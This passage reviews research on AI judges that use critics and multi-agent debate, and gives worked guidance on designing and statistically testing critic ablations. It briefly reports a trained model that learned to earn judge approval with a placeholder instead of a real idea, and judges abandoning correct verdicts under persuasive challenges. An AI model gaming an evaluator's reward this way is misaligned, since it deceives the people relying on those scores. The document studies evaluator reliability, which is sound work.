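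The improvement from no debate to three rounds is too large to dismiss in this way. If the judge and the human labels each marked about 30% of responses as unsafe, the improvement would mean that accuracy rose from about 82% to 89%. The debate would then have corrected at least 38% of the wrong verdicts, and more if it also overturned some correct ones.

Three rounds of debate cost 3.3 times as much as no debate, and Lin and colleagues did not test repeated voting at the same cost. Voting alone seems unlikely to close a seven-point gap, because taking the majority of three runs gained only one to three points in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. A single judge that wrote a longer analysis before its verdict might close more of the gap.

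Spending more does not guarantee a gain either. JailJudge, an earlier safety evaluator with several agents, cost slightly more with the same model, at $4.30, but reached a kappa of only 0.555. A single GPT-4o judge reached 0.759 for $9.03, so debate brought a small model close to a larger one at less than half the price. The labels may slightly favour GPT-4o, because reviewers rechecked a label only when any two of the label, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek judge's score differed by more than two points.

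### Removing the critic from a larger team

Lin and colleagues removed the whole debate at once, so their results do not show what the critic contributed. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) removed roles one at a time. Their judge rewards a model in training when the model's research idea matches the central idea of a real paper. False approvals are especially harmful here because the model learns to produce more of whatever earned them. In one case, the model learned to write a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea, found that it matched the paper, and approved the placeholder.

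The full team had four roles, all played by GPT-OSS-120B. A Moderator kept the discussion on research methods, an Analyst compared the two ideas piece by piece, a Critic challenged the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator gave the verdict. Salimi and colleagues tested each version on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. The table gives precision, the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the judge approved.

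| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | Between 0.78 and 0.92 | Above 0.205 |
| Without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Without the Analyst | 0.780 | Not stated |
| Without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Without the Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Full team plus another Critic and Analyst | 0.924 | 0.200 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final choice) | 1.00 | 0.300 |
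| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The ranges for the full team follow from the paper's descriptions of which changes raised or lowered its results. Removing the Analyst greatly reduced precision, while removing the Critic had a smaller effect. Adding another Critic and another Analyst made the team more cautious and cut recall to 0.200. Because they were added together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. But teams with several Analysts and no Critic had higher recall, so the extra Critic is the more likely cause of the drop.

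Salimi and colleagues eventually dropped both the Critic and the Moderator. In the final version, two Analysts challenge each other, and the Evaluator decides. This version made no false approvals in five runs, but it was less accurate overall than a single call (0.78 against 0.82) because it rejected 70% of the true matches.

The perfect precision is also based on few approvals. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were true matches, and the final judge approved about 17 of them per run. Even with no mistakes in 17 approvals, true precision could be as low as 84%, about the same as the single call's. The team had also used the same 177 ideas to compare more than 50 judge prompts, so the winning version may do worse on new ideas. The study didn't test requiring several single calls to all approve, as in MagicSchool's unanimous panels, which would have been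 a natural comparison.

### Critics with no advantage over the judge

In all of these experiments, the critic or debaters ran on the same model as the judge, and the single-judge baseline had less compute.

| Study | Items with human labels | Runs reported | Compute for the single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 80 comparisons and 360 replies | 1 | 1 call against 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,600 summaries and 360 replies | 1 | 1 call against up to 9 with four rounds |
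| Kumar and colleagues | 1,600 summaries and 360 replies | 1 | About a twelfth of the running time |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,030 comparisons | 1 | 1 call against several; nine votes tested separately |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,100 responses | 1 | 30% of the cost of three rounds |
| Salimi and colleagues | 177 ideas | 5 | 1 call against at least 3 |

Only Liu and colleagues compared debate with a simple majority vote, and the vote did better. The nine votes and the debates did not have exactly equal budgets, but of the six studies, this one comes closest to a fair test of whether debate is a better use of extra calls.

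Training can give a critic information that the judge lacks. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to assess proposed machine-learning experiments so that a system can run fewer of them. The critic first learned from about 11,000 critiques by Gemini, then from 15,500 proposals with known experimental results.

| Critic | Accuracy on about 1,500 proposals |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 49.9% |
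| Qwen-3.5-35B, untrained | 49.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, untrained for this task | 54.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B after learning from critiques | 62.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B after both stages | 66.7% |

The small trained critic was 12 points more accurate than the much more capable Gemini model that generated its initial training data. The experiment measured the critic's own verdicts, with no human labels and no separate judge for it to advise. It therefore shows that training can produce a better-informed critic, but not that a judge would make good use of one.

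Other recent projects also train critics on outcomes that a computer can check. *SWE-Critix* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on a coding agent's work matches the result of software tests. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a small critic to find answers that misquote data from a table. Many judging tasks have no such check, so training a critic for them would require human labels or another model's judgments.

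*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a setup closer to the role of a critic in an evaluator. It rewards the critic for how well another model, which stays unchanged, performs after reading its advice. According to the paper, on short tasks without tools, the critic's best strategy may be to solve the problem itself and tell the other model to copy the solution. Judging a pair of answers is often such a task, so a critic trained this way could just become a better judge. The developer could then use it alone, without running the first judge.

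Bad criticism can also mislead a judge, especially a weak one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and used their verdicts to train other models. Judges that wrote the verdict first generally produced the best models. One explanation the paper offers is that a wrong critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict. A critique written after the final verdict avoids this risk but cannot correct a mistake.

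## Critics and debate tested for stability

Most researchers who compared critics with human labels ran each evaluator once, so their results cannot show whether it would give the same verdict again. A critic might make verdicts more consistent by pointing out something that settles a close call, or less consistent by giving the judge a second text that can vary between runs. Two groups have tested a critic's effect on consistency by changing the input in ways that should not affect the verdict, and a third has measured how much debate changes a judge's accuracy.

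### A critic told to disagree

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model compare two answers by scoring each from 1 to 10 and giving its reasons. A critic model then criticized this evaluation and gave its own scores. The critic's prompt required at least two critical points about every evaluation, and the researchers encouraged it to reach a different judgment. The judge read the criticism and either kept or changed its scores. This continued for three rounds, even if the two models already agreed, and the answer with the higher final score from the judge won.

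In one published example, the two answers were Python programs that sort a list of words. The judge scored them 8 and 4. The critic objected that the judge had ignored a problem with capital letters, and gave 7 and 3. The judge then changed its scores to match the critic's.

The four models were a Qwen 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Ma and colleagues combined them into nine pairs of judge and critic, some with the same model in both roles. They used 480 comparisons from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set with human preference labels. To test for bias, they changed the prompt for both models in one of four ways:

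- They swapped the two answers.
- They replaced the second answer with a longer version.
- They added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- They told the models to reason step by step before judging.

Consistency is the share of comparisons that get the same verdict with the original and the changed prompt. The table shows it for the Qwen 32B judge on MT-Bench, first without a critic and then after one round with each of four critics.

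| Critic | Answers swapped | Longer second answer | Majority opinion | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
| Same model as judge | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.644 |

When the answers swapped places, the fall in consistency with the Llama critic was about nine comparisons out of 480, which could be chance. With DeepSeek-V3 it was about 85. Consistency fell after the first round in all 72 combinations of the nine pairs, two test sets and four kinds of change. The average fall was 9 percentage points for swapped answers, 8 for the longer answer, 4 for the majority opinion and 11 for step-by-step reasoning. Average consistency was only 0.4 points higher after three rounds than after one.

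Not every inconsistent verdict in these tests is a sign of bias. A judge that reasons step by step may change its verdict to correct a mistake, and the measure counts that as an inconsistency. It also counts cases where a judge turns against an answer because it has become longer, which is the opposite of the bias the test is meant to detect.

### Bias or randomness

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the judges' biases. But the debate may also have made the verdicts more random, and the consistency figures cannot separate these two effects.

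Suppose answer order has no effect on a judge, but each verdict has a 28% chance of departing from the judge's usual one. If there are no ties, two verdicts on the same pair agree with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. Now suppose a second judge has no randomness but always picks the first answer on 40% of pairs, so its verdicts also agree 60% of the time when the answers are swapped. Running the original prompt twice would distinguish the two judges, because the first would agree with itself about 60% of the time and the second 100%.

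Ma and colleagues do not report running the original prompts a second time. They set the temperature to 0.01 and fixed the random seeds, which should have removed most of the sampling noise. However, they reached three of the four models through hosted services, whose outputs can still vary, and each round of debate adds text that can amplify small differences. Even if the software were repeatable, a swap changes the prompt, so both models write something different, and the debate could reach another verdict for reasons unrelated to position. Testing a harmless edit, such as an extra line break, would show how often this happens.

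Some of the results suggest that general instability played a large part. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest consistency after a swap when it judged alone (0.821), but it caused the largest fall as a critic. The Qwen 32B model had the lowest consistency (0.772) and caused less than half as large a fall. The opposite would be expected if critics passed on their own position bias. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were also the two most disruptive critics under all four kinds of change, which suggests that they made the judge change its verdict more often in general. However, a uniform increase in randomness would not explain why the fall for the majority opinion was only about half as large as the others.

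### A critic that ignores answer order

Ma and colleagues also built a critic that should have no position bias. A language model normally processes text from left to right, so the first answer affects how it processes the second. PINE, an existing method, changes the model's internal attention so that it treats both answers the same way, whichever comes first. They applied PINE to Qwen1.5-32B and used the modified model as the critic for two judges. The table shows consistency after the two answers were swapped.

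| Judge and test set | No critic | Same model as critic, three rounds | PINE critic, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.648 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CALM-Alignment | 0.793 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM-Alignment | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.788 |

With the PINE critic, most of the fall in consistency disappeared. GPT-4o-mini became slightly more consistent than without a critic, while Llama stayed about the same on one test set and became less consistent on the other. This shows that adding a critic does not always make verdicts less stable.

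It is less clear that PINE was the reason. Qwen1.5-32B is older than the other critics and may have changed fewer verdicts because it was less persuasive. Using the same Qwen model without PINE would have tested this, but Ma and colleagues did not include that critic.

### A meta-judge in place of a critic

The same study tested a design with no debate. Two to four models judge each comparison independently. A meta-judge then reads their evaluations and either selects the best one or writes its own verdict.

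Overall consistency was 1.4 points lower than when the meta-judge model worked alone, a much smaller drop than the 8 points or so in the first round of debate. It did not fall significantly with three or four evaluations. GPT-4o-mini achieved the best result for swapped answers as a meta-judge that wrote its own verdict. With three evaluations from other models, its consistency rose from 0.793 to 0.846 on MT-Bench and from 0.793 to 0.859 on CALM-Alignment.

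One likely reason is that the judges do not read each other's evaluations, so one judge's mistake cannot spread to the others. Some of their random errors may also cancel out. However, the meta-judge was no better at recognizing an unbiased evaluation. When one of the evaluations came from the PINE model, the meta-judge selected it less often than it would have by chance.

### ChatEval in both orders

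Feng and colleagues also used SAGE to measure how unstable ChatEval's verdicts were when the two answers swapped places. Its three agents, all running on the same model, played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, and took turns speaking for two rounds.

Debate raised instability for Qwen3-4B by 158% on the easy set and 69% on the hard set. For Qwen3-30B, debate raised instability by 45% on the easy set but lowered it by 20% on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that debates "often hurt", and "often" seems to allow for that one improvement.

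The improvement depends on the baseline. The single-judge figures in this comparison match those for judges that had to give a verdict without explaining it. Debating agents explain themselves, so a judge that explains its verdict is a fairer baseline. Feng and colleagues report results for that kind of judge elsewhere in the paper.

| Model and test set | Single judge, no explanation | Single judge, explanation | ChatEval |
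|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.518 |

In all four cases, ChatEval was less stable than a judge that explains its verdict. On the hard set, asking Qwen3-30B for an explanation helped nearly twice as much as debate and took only one call. The evidence against this form of debate is therefore stronger than the paper's own comparison suggests, though it comes from only two models of the same family.

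Feng and colleagues also checked whether their debate settings caused the instability. They cut the debate to one round, replaced the psychologist with a member of the general public, and had the agents speak simultaneously. Every version was less stable than a single judge.

To explain the results, the researchers published two debates in which the later speakers mostly repeated the first. One concerned tektites, natural glass formed by meteorite impacts. The first agent, Alice, wrongly insisted that the Chicxulub impact had produced none and rejected the answer that mentioned them. Bob and Carol accepted this without checking, and all three chose the worse answer. In the second round, Alice listed herself among the agents she agreed with.

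These examples show how one agent's mistake can decide a debate. But agents following the first speaker does not by itself explain why Qwen3-4B's instability on the easy set rose from 0.13 to 0.33, because a group that only followed its first speaker would be about as stable as that speaker. Either the first agent was much less stable as a critic than as an ordinary judge, or the later discussion added instability. Testing the critic role alone would help show which.

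As in the study by Ma and colleagues, randomness could explain part of the rise. Sampling noise probably had little effect on single judges, since the instability of Qwen3-4B on the hard set stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature increased from 0.1 to 0.9. Feng and colleagues do not describe any repeated runs or temperature tests for ChatEval.

### A weak judge paired with a strong one

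Yang and colleagues found much larger effects, but on accuracy. In debates between two judges on LLMBar, they compared the accuracy of decisions after the first round and at the end.

| Pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-5.1 | +0.317 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.305 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and mimo-v2-pro | +0.289 |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 | +0.243 |
| Two models of the same family, or two top judges | +0.005 to +0.050 |

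The debates between Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached an accuracy of 0.897, compared with 0.900 for GLM-5.1 alone. A developer with access to GLM-5.1 would therefore have gained no accuracy by adding the weaker judge. Debate seems only to have brought the decisions up to the stronger model's level.

These gains are harder to interpret because the code recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" without logging them. In later rounds, it replaced unreadable verdicts with the previous verdict. Yang and colleagues also did not save the raw replies, and they warn against attributing the gains to deliberation.

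The defaults could have raised measured accuracy without any persuasion. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, but the code cannot read half of its first-round replies and records them as "A". If "A" is correct in half of those cases, the judge's measured first-round accuracy is 70%. If the code can read all its later replies, measured accuracy rises to 90% even though the judge never changed an answer.

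Unreadable replies probably did not cause most of the gain. If the strong judges' first replies had often been unreadable, debates between two top judges should also have shown large gains, but they did not. The weak judge's unreadable replies are also an unlikely cause. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3% of comparisons when its verdicts were readable, so replacing default "A"s with its own verdicts would not have helped. The gain more likely came from the strong judge's contribution, but the records cannot show whether the weak judge followed the strong judge's arguments or just copied its verdict.

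The same defaults would also distort a test of stability. If the test swaps the order of the answers and both of the judge's replies are unreadable, the code records "A" both times. Since "A" refers to a different answer after the swap, this looks like position bias. In later rounds, an unreadable reply looks as if the judge kept its verdict.

### What changes a model's answer

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied debate outside judging, testing whether models respond to arguments or to something simpler. It made models answer immediately after reading another agent's message, before they could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate were already fixed at that point, compared with 22.3% when the model reconsidered its answer without a message from another agent. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. If judges behave similarly,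 the critic's scores may matter more than its reasons, as in the example where the judge adopted the scores 7 and 3.

A model can also change its answer just because it is asked to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when a model reconsiders alone, after seeing other agents' answers, or after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues included a judge that reconsidered alone, so some of the instability they found may come from asking the judge to decide again.

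Agents that all agree at the end of a debate can still be wrong, and they can all agree on a different answer when the debate is repeated. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached consensus on 83.5% of hard arithmetic problems after debating, compared with 73.0% when each copy corrected its own work. In one comparison, however, accuracy was lower with debate (62.0%) than with self-correction (65.3%).

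Newer models may be harder to persuade. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of models discuss 50 opinion questions. The groups included several versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. For each turn, a model received friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in two-model debates, models changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns.

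Qian also instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other model then changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The instruction therefore affected what the models wrote far more than their choice of answer.

One reason may be that the models could see their earlier answers. Before the discussion, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. This rose to 93.0% once the text it read included its own answer. A judge that writes down a verdict before reading a critic's comments may be less likely to change it for the same reason.

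These results do not transfer directly to judging, because opinion questions have no correct answer for a critic to point to. Still, they suggest that the large drops in consistency that Ma and colleagues found may not apply to the judges of late 2026, which nobody seems to have tested this way.

### Why accuracy can rise while consistency falls

Some of the critics tested against human labels improved agreement with people, but most of the critics in this section made verdicts less consistent. The same critic can do both if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils but changes different verdicts each time it runs.

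Suppose a judge is right on 70% of items and always repeats its verdicts. On each run, a critic corrects a share c of the wrong verdicts and overturns a share h of the right ones, at random. The chance that two runs agree is:

agreement = 0.7 × ((1 − h)² + h²) + 0.3 × ((1 − c)² + c²)

| Critic | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
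| None | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Strong | 90% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Useful but erratic | 50% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Weak but insistent | 30% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The erratic critic raises accuracy by eight points, to 0.78, but two runs with it disagree on 28% of items. If the critic changed the same verdicts on every run, accuracy would still be 0.78 and agreement between runs would stay at 1.00.

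The same critic can make a stable judge less consistent and an unstable judge more consistent. If the judge's errors were independent between runs, two runs without a critic would agree on only 58% of items, and adding the erratic critic would raise that to 66%. This pattern fits the SAGE results, where the only baseline that ChatEval improved on was also the least stable, at 0.649.

The studies also measured different things. Chan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared one run with human labels, using overall figures that can stay steady while individual verdicts change. Ma and colleagues and Feng and colleagues counted every changed verdict, including improvements. Ma and colleagues report only consistency, although the human labels in CALM-Alignment would have let them report accuracy too. DeepSeek-V3, the critic that reduced consistency most, may have been correcting some of the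 judge's mistakes.

Critic strength is probably the main reason some debates raised accuracy much more than others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, large gains appeared only when one judge was much stronger than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that the whole gain from debate came from the critic's first message, and that further rounds did not help if the critic was no better than the judge. Wu, Li and Li (2025) found in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* that the models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most on logic puzzles, while the order of discussion had little effect. ChatEval used the same model for every agent, so its critic was no stronger than the other agents.

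The effect of the critic's instructions is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that a devil's advocate improved agreement with people more than a neutral critic did. Ma and colleagues also told their critic to disagree, and strengthened the prompt because smaller models often failed to criticize. A critic that objects to every verdict will also object to correct ones, which could explain much of the lost consistency. But Ma and colleagues did not test a neutral critic, and Kim and colleagues did not measure consistency, so there is no direct evidence that the instruction to disagree caused the loss.

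None of the studies reported here ran a judge with a critic repeatedly on identical input and measured how often its verdicts on each item agreed, so there is no estimate of a critic's effect on the flip rate. Salimi and colleagues came closest. They ran their team of analysts five times, but used the runs to measure precision and recall. There is good evidence that some critics make verdicts more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

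## How to design and read an ablation of a critic

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The simplest ablation of a critic compares a judge with and without one. If the judge is more accurate with the critic, the criticism may have helped, but so may a second look at the answers or the extra computation. Telling these explanations apart requires several versions of the evaluator, called arms, and repeated runs of each.

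Suppose a company uses a small model to choose the better of two customer-service replies and wants to know whether to add a critic.

### The question and the outcomes

"Does a critic help?" is too vague to test, because it leaves out the alternative. A better question for this company is whether a critic makes the verdicts more accurate than the same money spent on extra votes. A critic can improve one quality of an evaluator and damage another, so the study needs separate outcomes:

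- Validity is the share of final verdicts that match reference labels. The researcher should also record how many wrong first verdicts the critic stage corrects and how many right ones it overturns.
- Self-agreement is the share of items on which two complete runs on the same input give the same verdict.
- Order stability depends on how often the verdict changes when the two replies swap places, minus how often it changes on a rerun in the same order.

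The company should name its main outcome and the smallest worthwhile improvement before it collects any data. Here, these are accuracy and a gain of 3 percentage points.

### The arms

| Arm | Procedure | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | One verdict | The starting point |
| Repeated votes | Majority of independent verdicts, at the cost of the critic arm | Whether extra compute explains the gain |
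| Self-revision | The judge rereads its own verdict and decides again | Whether a second look is enough |
| Shuffled critique | The judge reads a critique written for another item | Whether any objection has the same effect |
| Same-model critic | A second call to the judge's own model writes the critique | Whether criticism helps without a more capable model |
| Stronger critic | A more capable model writes the critique | Whether the critic's ability matters |
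| Stronger model alone | The more capable model judges by itself | Whether the first judge is still needed |

In each run, the judge should give one first verdict per item, and every arm that revises a verdict should start from that one. Any difference between those arms then comes from what happened after the first verdict. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) similarly applies several decision rules to the same debates, so differences between debates cannot affect the comparison.

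Researchers often leave out the shuffled critique, but judges can react strongly to being challenged, whatever the challenge contains. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero. An exact rerun changed two of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the next message argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. The most effective messages merely cited disagreeing experts, and they changed 74% of verdicts.

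Most of these changes were for the worse. The judges abandoned 45% of their right verdicts and corrected 54% of their wrong ones. Since 68% of the verdicts were right at first, accuracy would fall to about 55%. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to support without regard to the judge's verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, about as often away from the supported answer as towards it. The challenge seems to have made the judges less sure of their verdicts without persuading them of the supported answer.

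Shuffled critiques should be ones written for similar items, and they should oppose the judge's verdict as often as the real critiques do. The judge may still dismiss them because they were clearly written for another item, so an objection with no reasons is a useful extra control.

An irrelevant text can even appear to help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge a source document to help it find errors, then replaced it with an equally long document from a different item in the same task. The judge marked more passages as wrong, some of which happened to contain errors. Counting only the errors found would have made the wrong document look like an improvement.

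### Matching the compute

An initial verdict, a critique and a revised verdict cost more than three independent votes, even though both take three calls, because the later calls also have to read what the earlier ones wrote. Suppose the instructions and the two replies take 2,000 tokens, each call writes 300, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

| Arm | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in input tokens |
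|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, critique and revision | 6,900 | 900 | 11,400 |
| Three separate votes | 6,000 | 900 | 10,500 |
| Six votes in one request, input charged once | 2,000 | 1,800 | 11,000 |

If the provider charges for the input only once when a request asks for several replies, as in Lail's tests, the company can buy six votes for the price of one critique. The fair number of votes therefore depends on the provider's pricing and the critic's price, so the arm with a stronger critic needs its own comparison.

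Arms with the same token limit don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) limited a single answer, three votes and a seven-call debate to 960 generated tokens each per question. The debate's rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance, but its closing statements and final verdict used about 15% of theirs. On some datasets, the debate still used more of the total than the votes did. The limit also didn't count the text each call had to read. Researchers should record how many tokens each arm reads and writes.

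Long debates can also exceed the models' context window. In *SLMJury* (2026), three of the debates between judges did not fit at the standard limit of 8,192 tokens, so the researchers ran them at half that limit and excluded them from the main comparison.

### Every item in every arm, more than once

In a crossed design, every arm judges every item, in both answer orders and in several runs. With 1,300 items, two orders and three runs, each arm gives 7,800 final verdicts, and the seven arms together give 54,600. If this costs too much, the company can do the repeat runs on only a random subset of the items, which makes the estimates of stability less precise. It should also interleave the arms over the same days, because a model update midway could otherwise affect one arm and not another.

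Repeated runs show whether the critic changes the same verdicts each time. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a single run cannot show this. Suppose the critic arm and the judge alone differ in correctness on 15% of items. If these are mostly the same items in every run, the researcher can look for what they have in common, but if the items change from run to run, much of the difference is noise.

If an ablation runs the same 1,300 items three times, the researcher should first average each item's results within an arm and then compare the arms item by item, because the 3,900 results are not independent.

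The study should also save every raw reply, critique and intermediate verdict, and mark the replies that the software could not read. Dropping unreadable replies can make accuracy appear to rise even when the critic has no effect on the verdicts. Suppose a judge alone is right on 780 of 1,000 items and a critic changes none of its verdicts, but the longer exchange makes 50 final replies unreadable. If the judge had been right on 25 of those 50 items, dropping them all gives the critic arm an accuracy of 755/950, or 79.5%, which looks like a gain of 1.5 points.

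Yang and colleagues avoided this in their comparisons of single judges by testing only items on which both judges gave readable verdicts. In this example, both arms would score 79.5% on the 950 such items. But unreadable verdicts would still cause the company problems in daily use, so the study should also report accuracy with them counted as wrong, which is 75.5%. Good software can read every verdict, as it did for all 18,240 in *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of whether judges become more lenient when they know the consequences of their verdicts.

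### When two parts do the same job

Suppose the company is also considering a rubric, and a test of all four combinations gives these accuracies:

| | No critic | Critic | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| Rubric | 81.0 | 81.5 | 0.5 |

The critic adds 2.0 points to the plain judge but only 0.5 to a judge that already has the rubric. One likely reason is that the critic and the rubric correct some of the same mistakes, such as a judge overlooking that a reply never answers the customer's question.

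Many ablations start from the full system and remove one part at a time. Here, removing the critic lowers the score by 0.5 points and removing the rubric lowers it by 1.5. Removing both lowers it by 3.5, which is more than the sum of the separate losses, 2.0. Adding one part at a time to the plain judge overestimates the combined effect instead, because the separate gains of 2.0 from the critic and 3.0 from the rubric add up to 5.0. The critic adds 0.5 points with the rubric and 2.0 without it, and the difference between these effects, −1.5 points, is called the interaction.

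Both figures for the critic are correct, but they measure different things. A company that already uses the rubric should expect the critic to add 0.5 points, and should keep the rubric in all seven arms of its study. It needs the other two combinations only to find out why the critic adds so little.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because the estimate combines the noise of four arms. If adding the critic switches 15% of items between correct and incorrect, both with and without the rubric, and the two sets of changes are unrelated, detecting a 1.5-point interaction would take more than 10,000 items. So an ablation on a few hundred items can't show that two parts work independently.

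### Testing a gain on paired items

Because every arm judges the same items, the researcher can compare them pair by pair. Suppose a pilot with 400 items gives these results:

| | Critic arm right | Critic arm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone right | 288 | 24 | 312 |
| Judge alone wrong | 36 | 52 | 88 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 81%. McNemar's test looks only at the 60 items on which one arm was right and the other wrong. If the critic made no difference to accuracy, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either arm. The test statistic is:

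(36 − 24)² ÷ (36 + 24) = 144 ÷ 60 = 2.4

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test, which treats the 60 items as coin tosses, gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a gain of 3 points on 400 items could easily be due to chance.

The same percentages on 1,300 items would mean 117 corrected verdicts and 78 spoiled ones. The statistic would then be 39² ÷ 195, or 7.8, with a p-value of about 0.006.

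### How many items it takes

Planning a study is different from testing a result, because a real gain of 3 points will look smaller than that in half of all samples. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. For a paired test at the 5% level, the approximate number of items is:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of items that change correctness ÷ gain²

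The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 15% of items changing and a gain of 3 points:

7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03² = 1,307

| True gain | 10% of items change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. The company would need about 47,000 items to detect the half-point gain from using the critic alongside the rubric, so it is better to decide in advance that half a point is too little to matter.

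Fifteen percent is a plausible share of items to change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two similar models is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For an accuracy of 78%, that is 0.17, or about 17% of items changing. Two arms that share a first verdict may differ less. Wang's data also come from models answering questions that have correct answers, rather than from judges, so a pilot would give a better estimate.

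Repeating the runs can reduce the number of questions needed. Wang splits the variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each answers its own sample of questions once. Using the same questions for both reduces this to 8 points. Averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

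If prediction noise contributes 0.10 of the 0.15 variance in the company's study, five runs per item would cut that part to 0.02 and the total to 0.07, so about 610 items would be enough. The study would need more than twice as many verdicts per arm but fewer than half as many labels, which is worthwhile if people have to write the labels. If the judge's verdicts rarely vary between runs, the extra runs will barely reduce the variance. Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 on one set of coding questions, while data noise dominated at 0.2.

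Prediction noise is better estimated from the variation within each question than from the standard deviation of overall scores across several runs, which many researchers report. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the within-question estimate is about 500 times less variable. The standard deviation across runs also leaves out data noise, so it does not show whether a gain would hold on new questions.

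### Related items, many comparisons and tuning

The calculation of 1,300 items assumes that they are independent. If the company generates five pairs of replies to each customer's question, the critic may help or hurt on several of them for the same reason. The number of items then grows by this factor:

1 + (items per question − 1) × correlation within a question

If the correlation between the critic's effects on items from the same question is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the study needs about 2,350 items. To account for this correlation, the researcher can resample whole questions, with all their items and runs, and recalculate the gain each time. Dutta and Moharir instead used a regression that allows for related results from the same prompt. Wang's estimates include no such correction.

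Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, or 63 across three outcomes. If 18 independent tests are run where no real differences exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 60%. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests on neighbouring versions of judge models and applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only two of the 18 differences remained significant after the correction.

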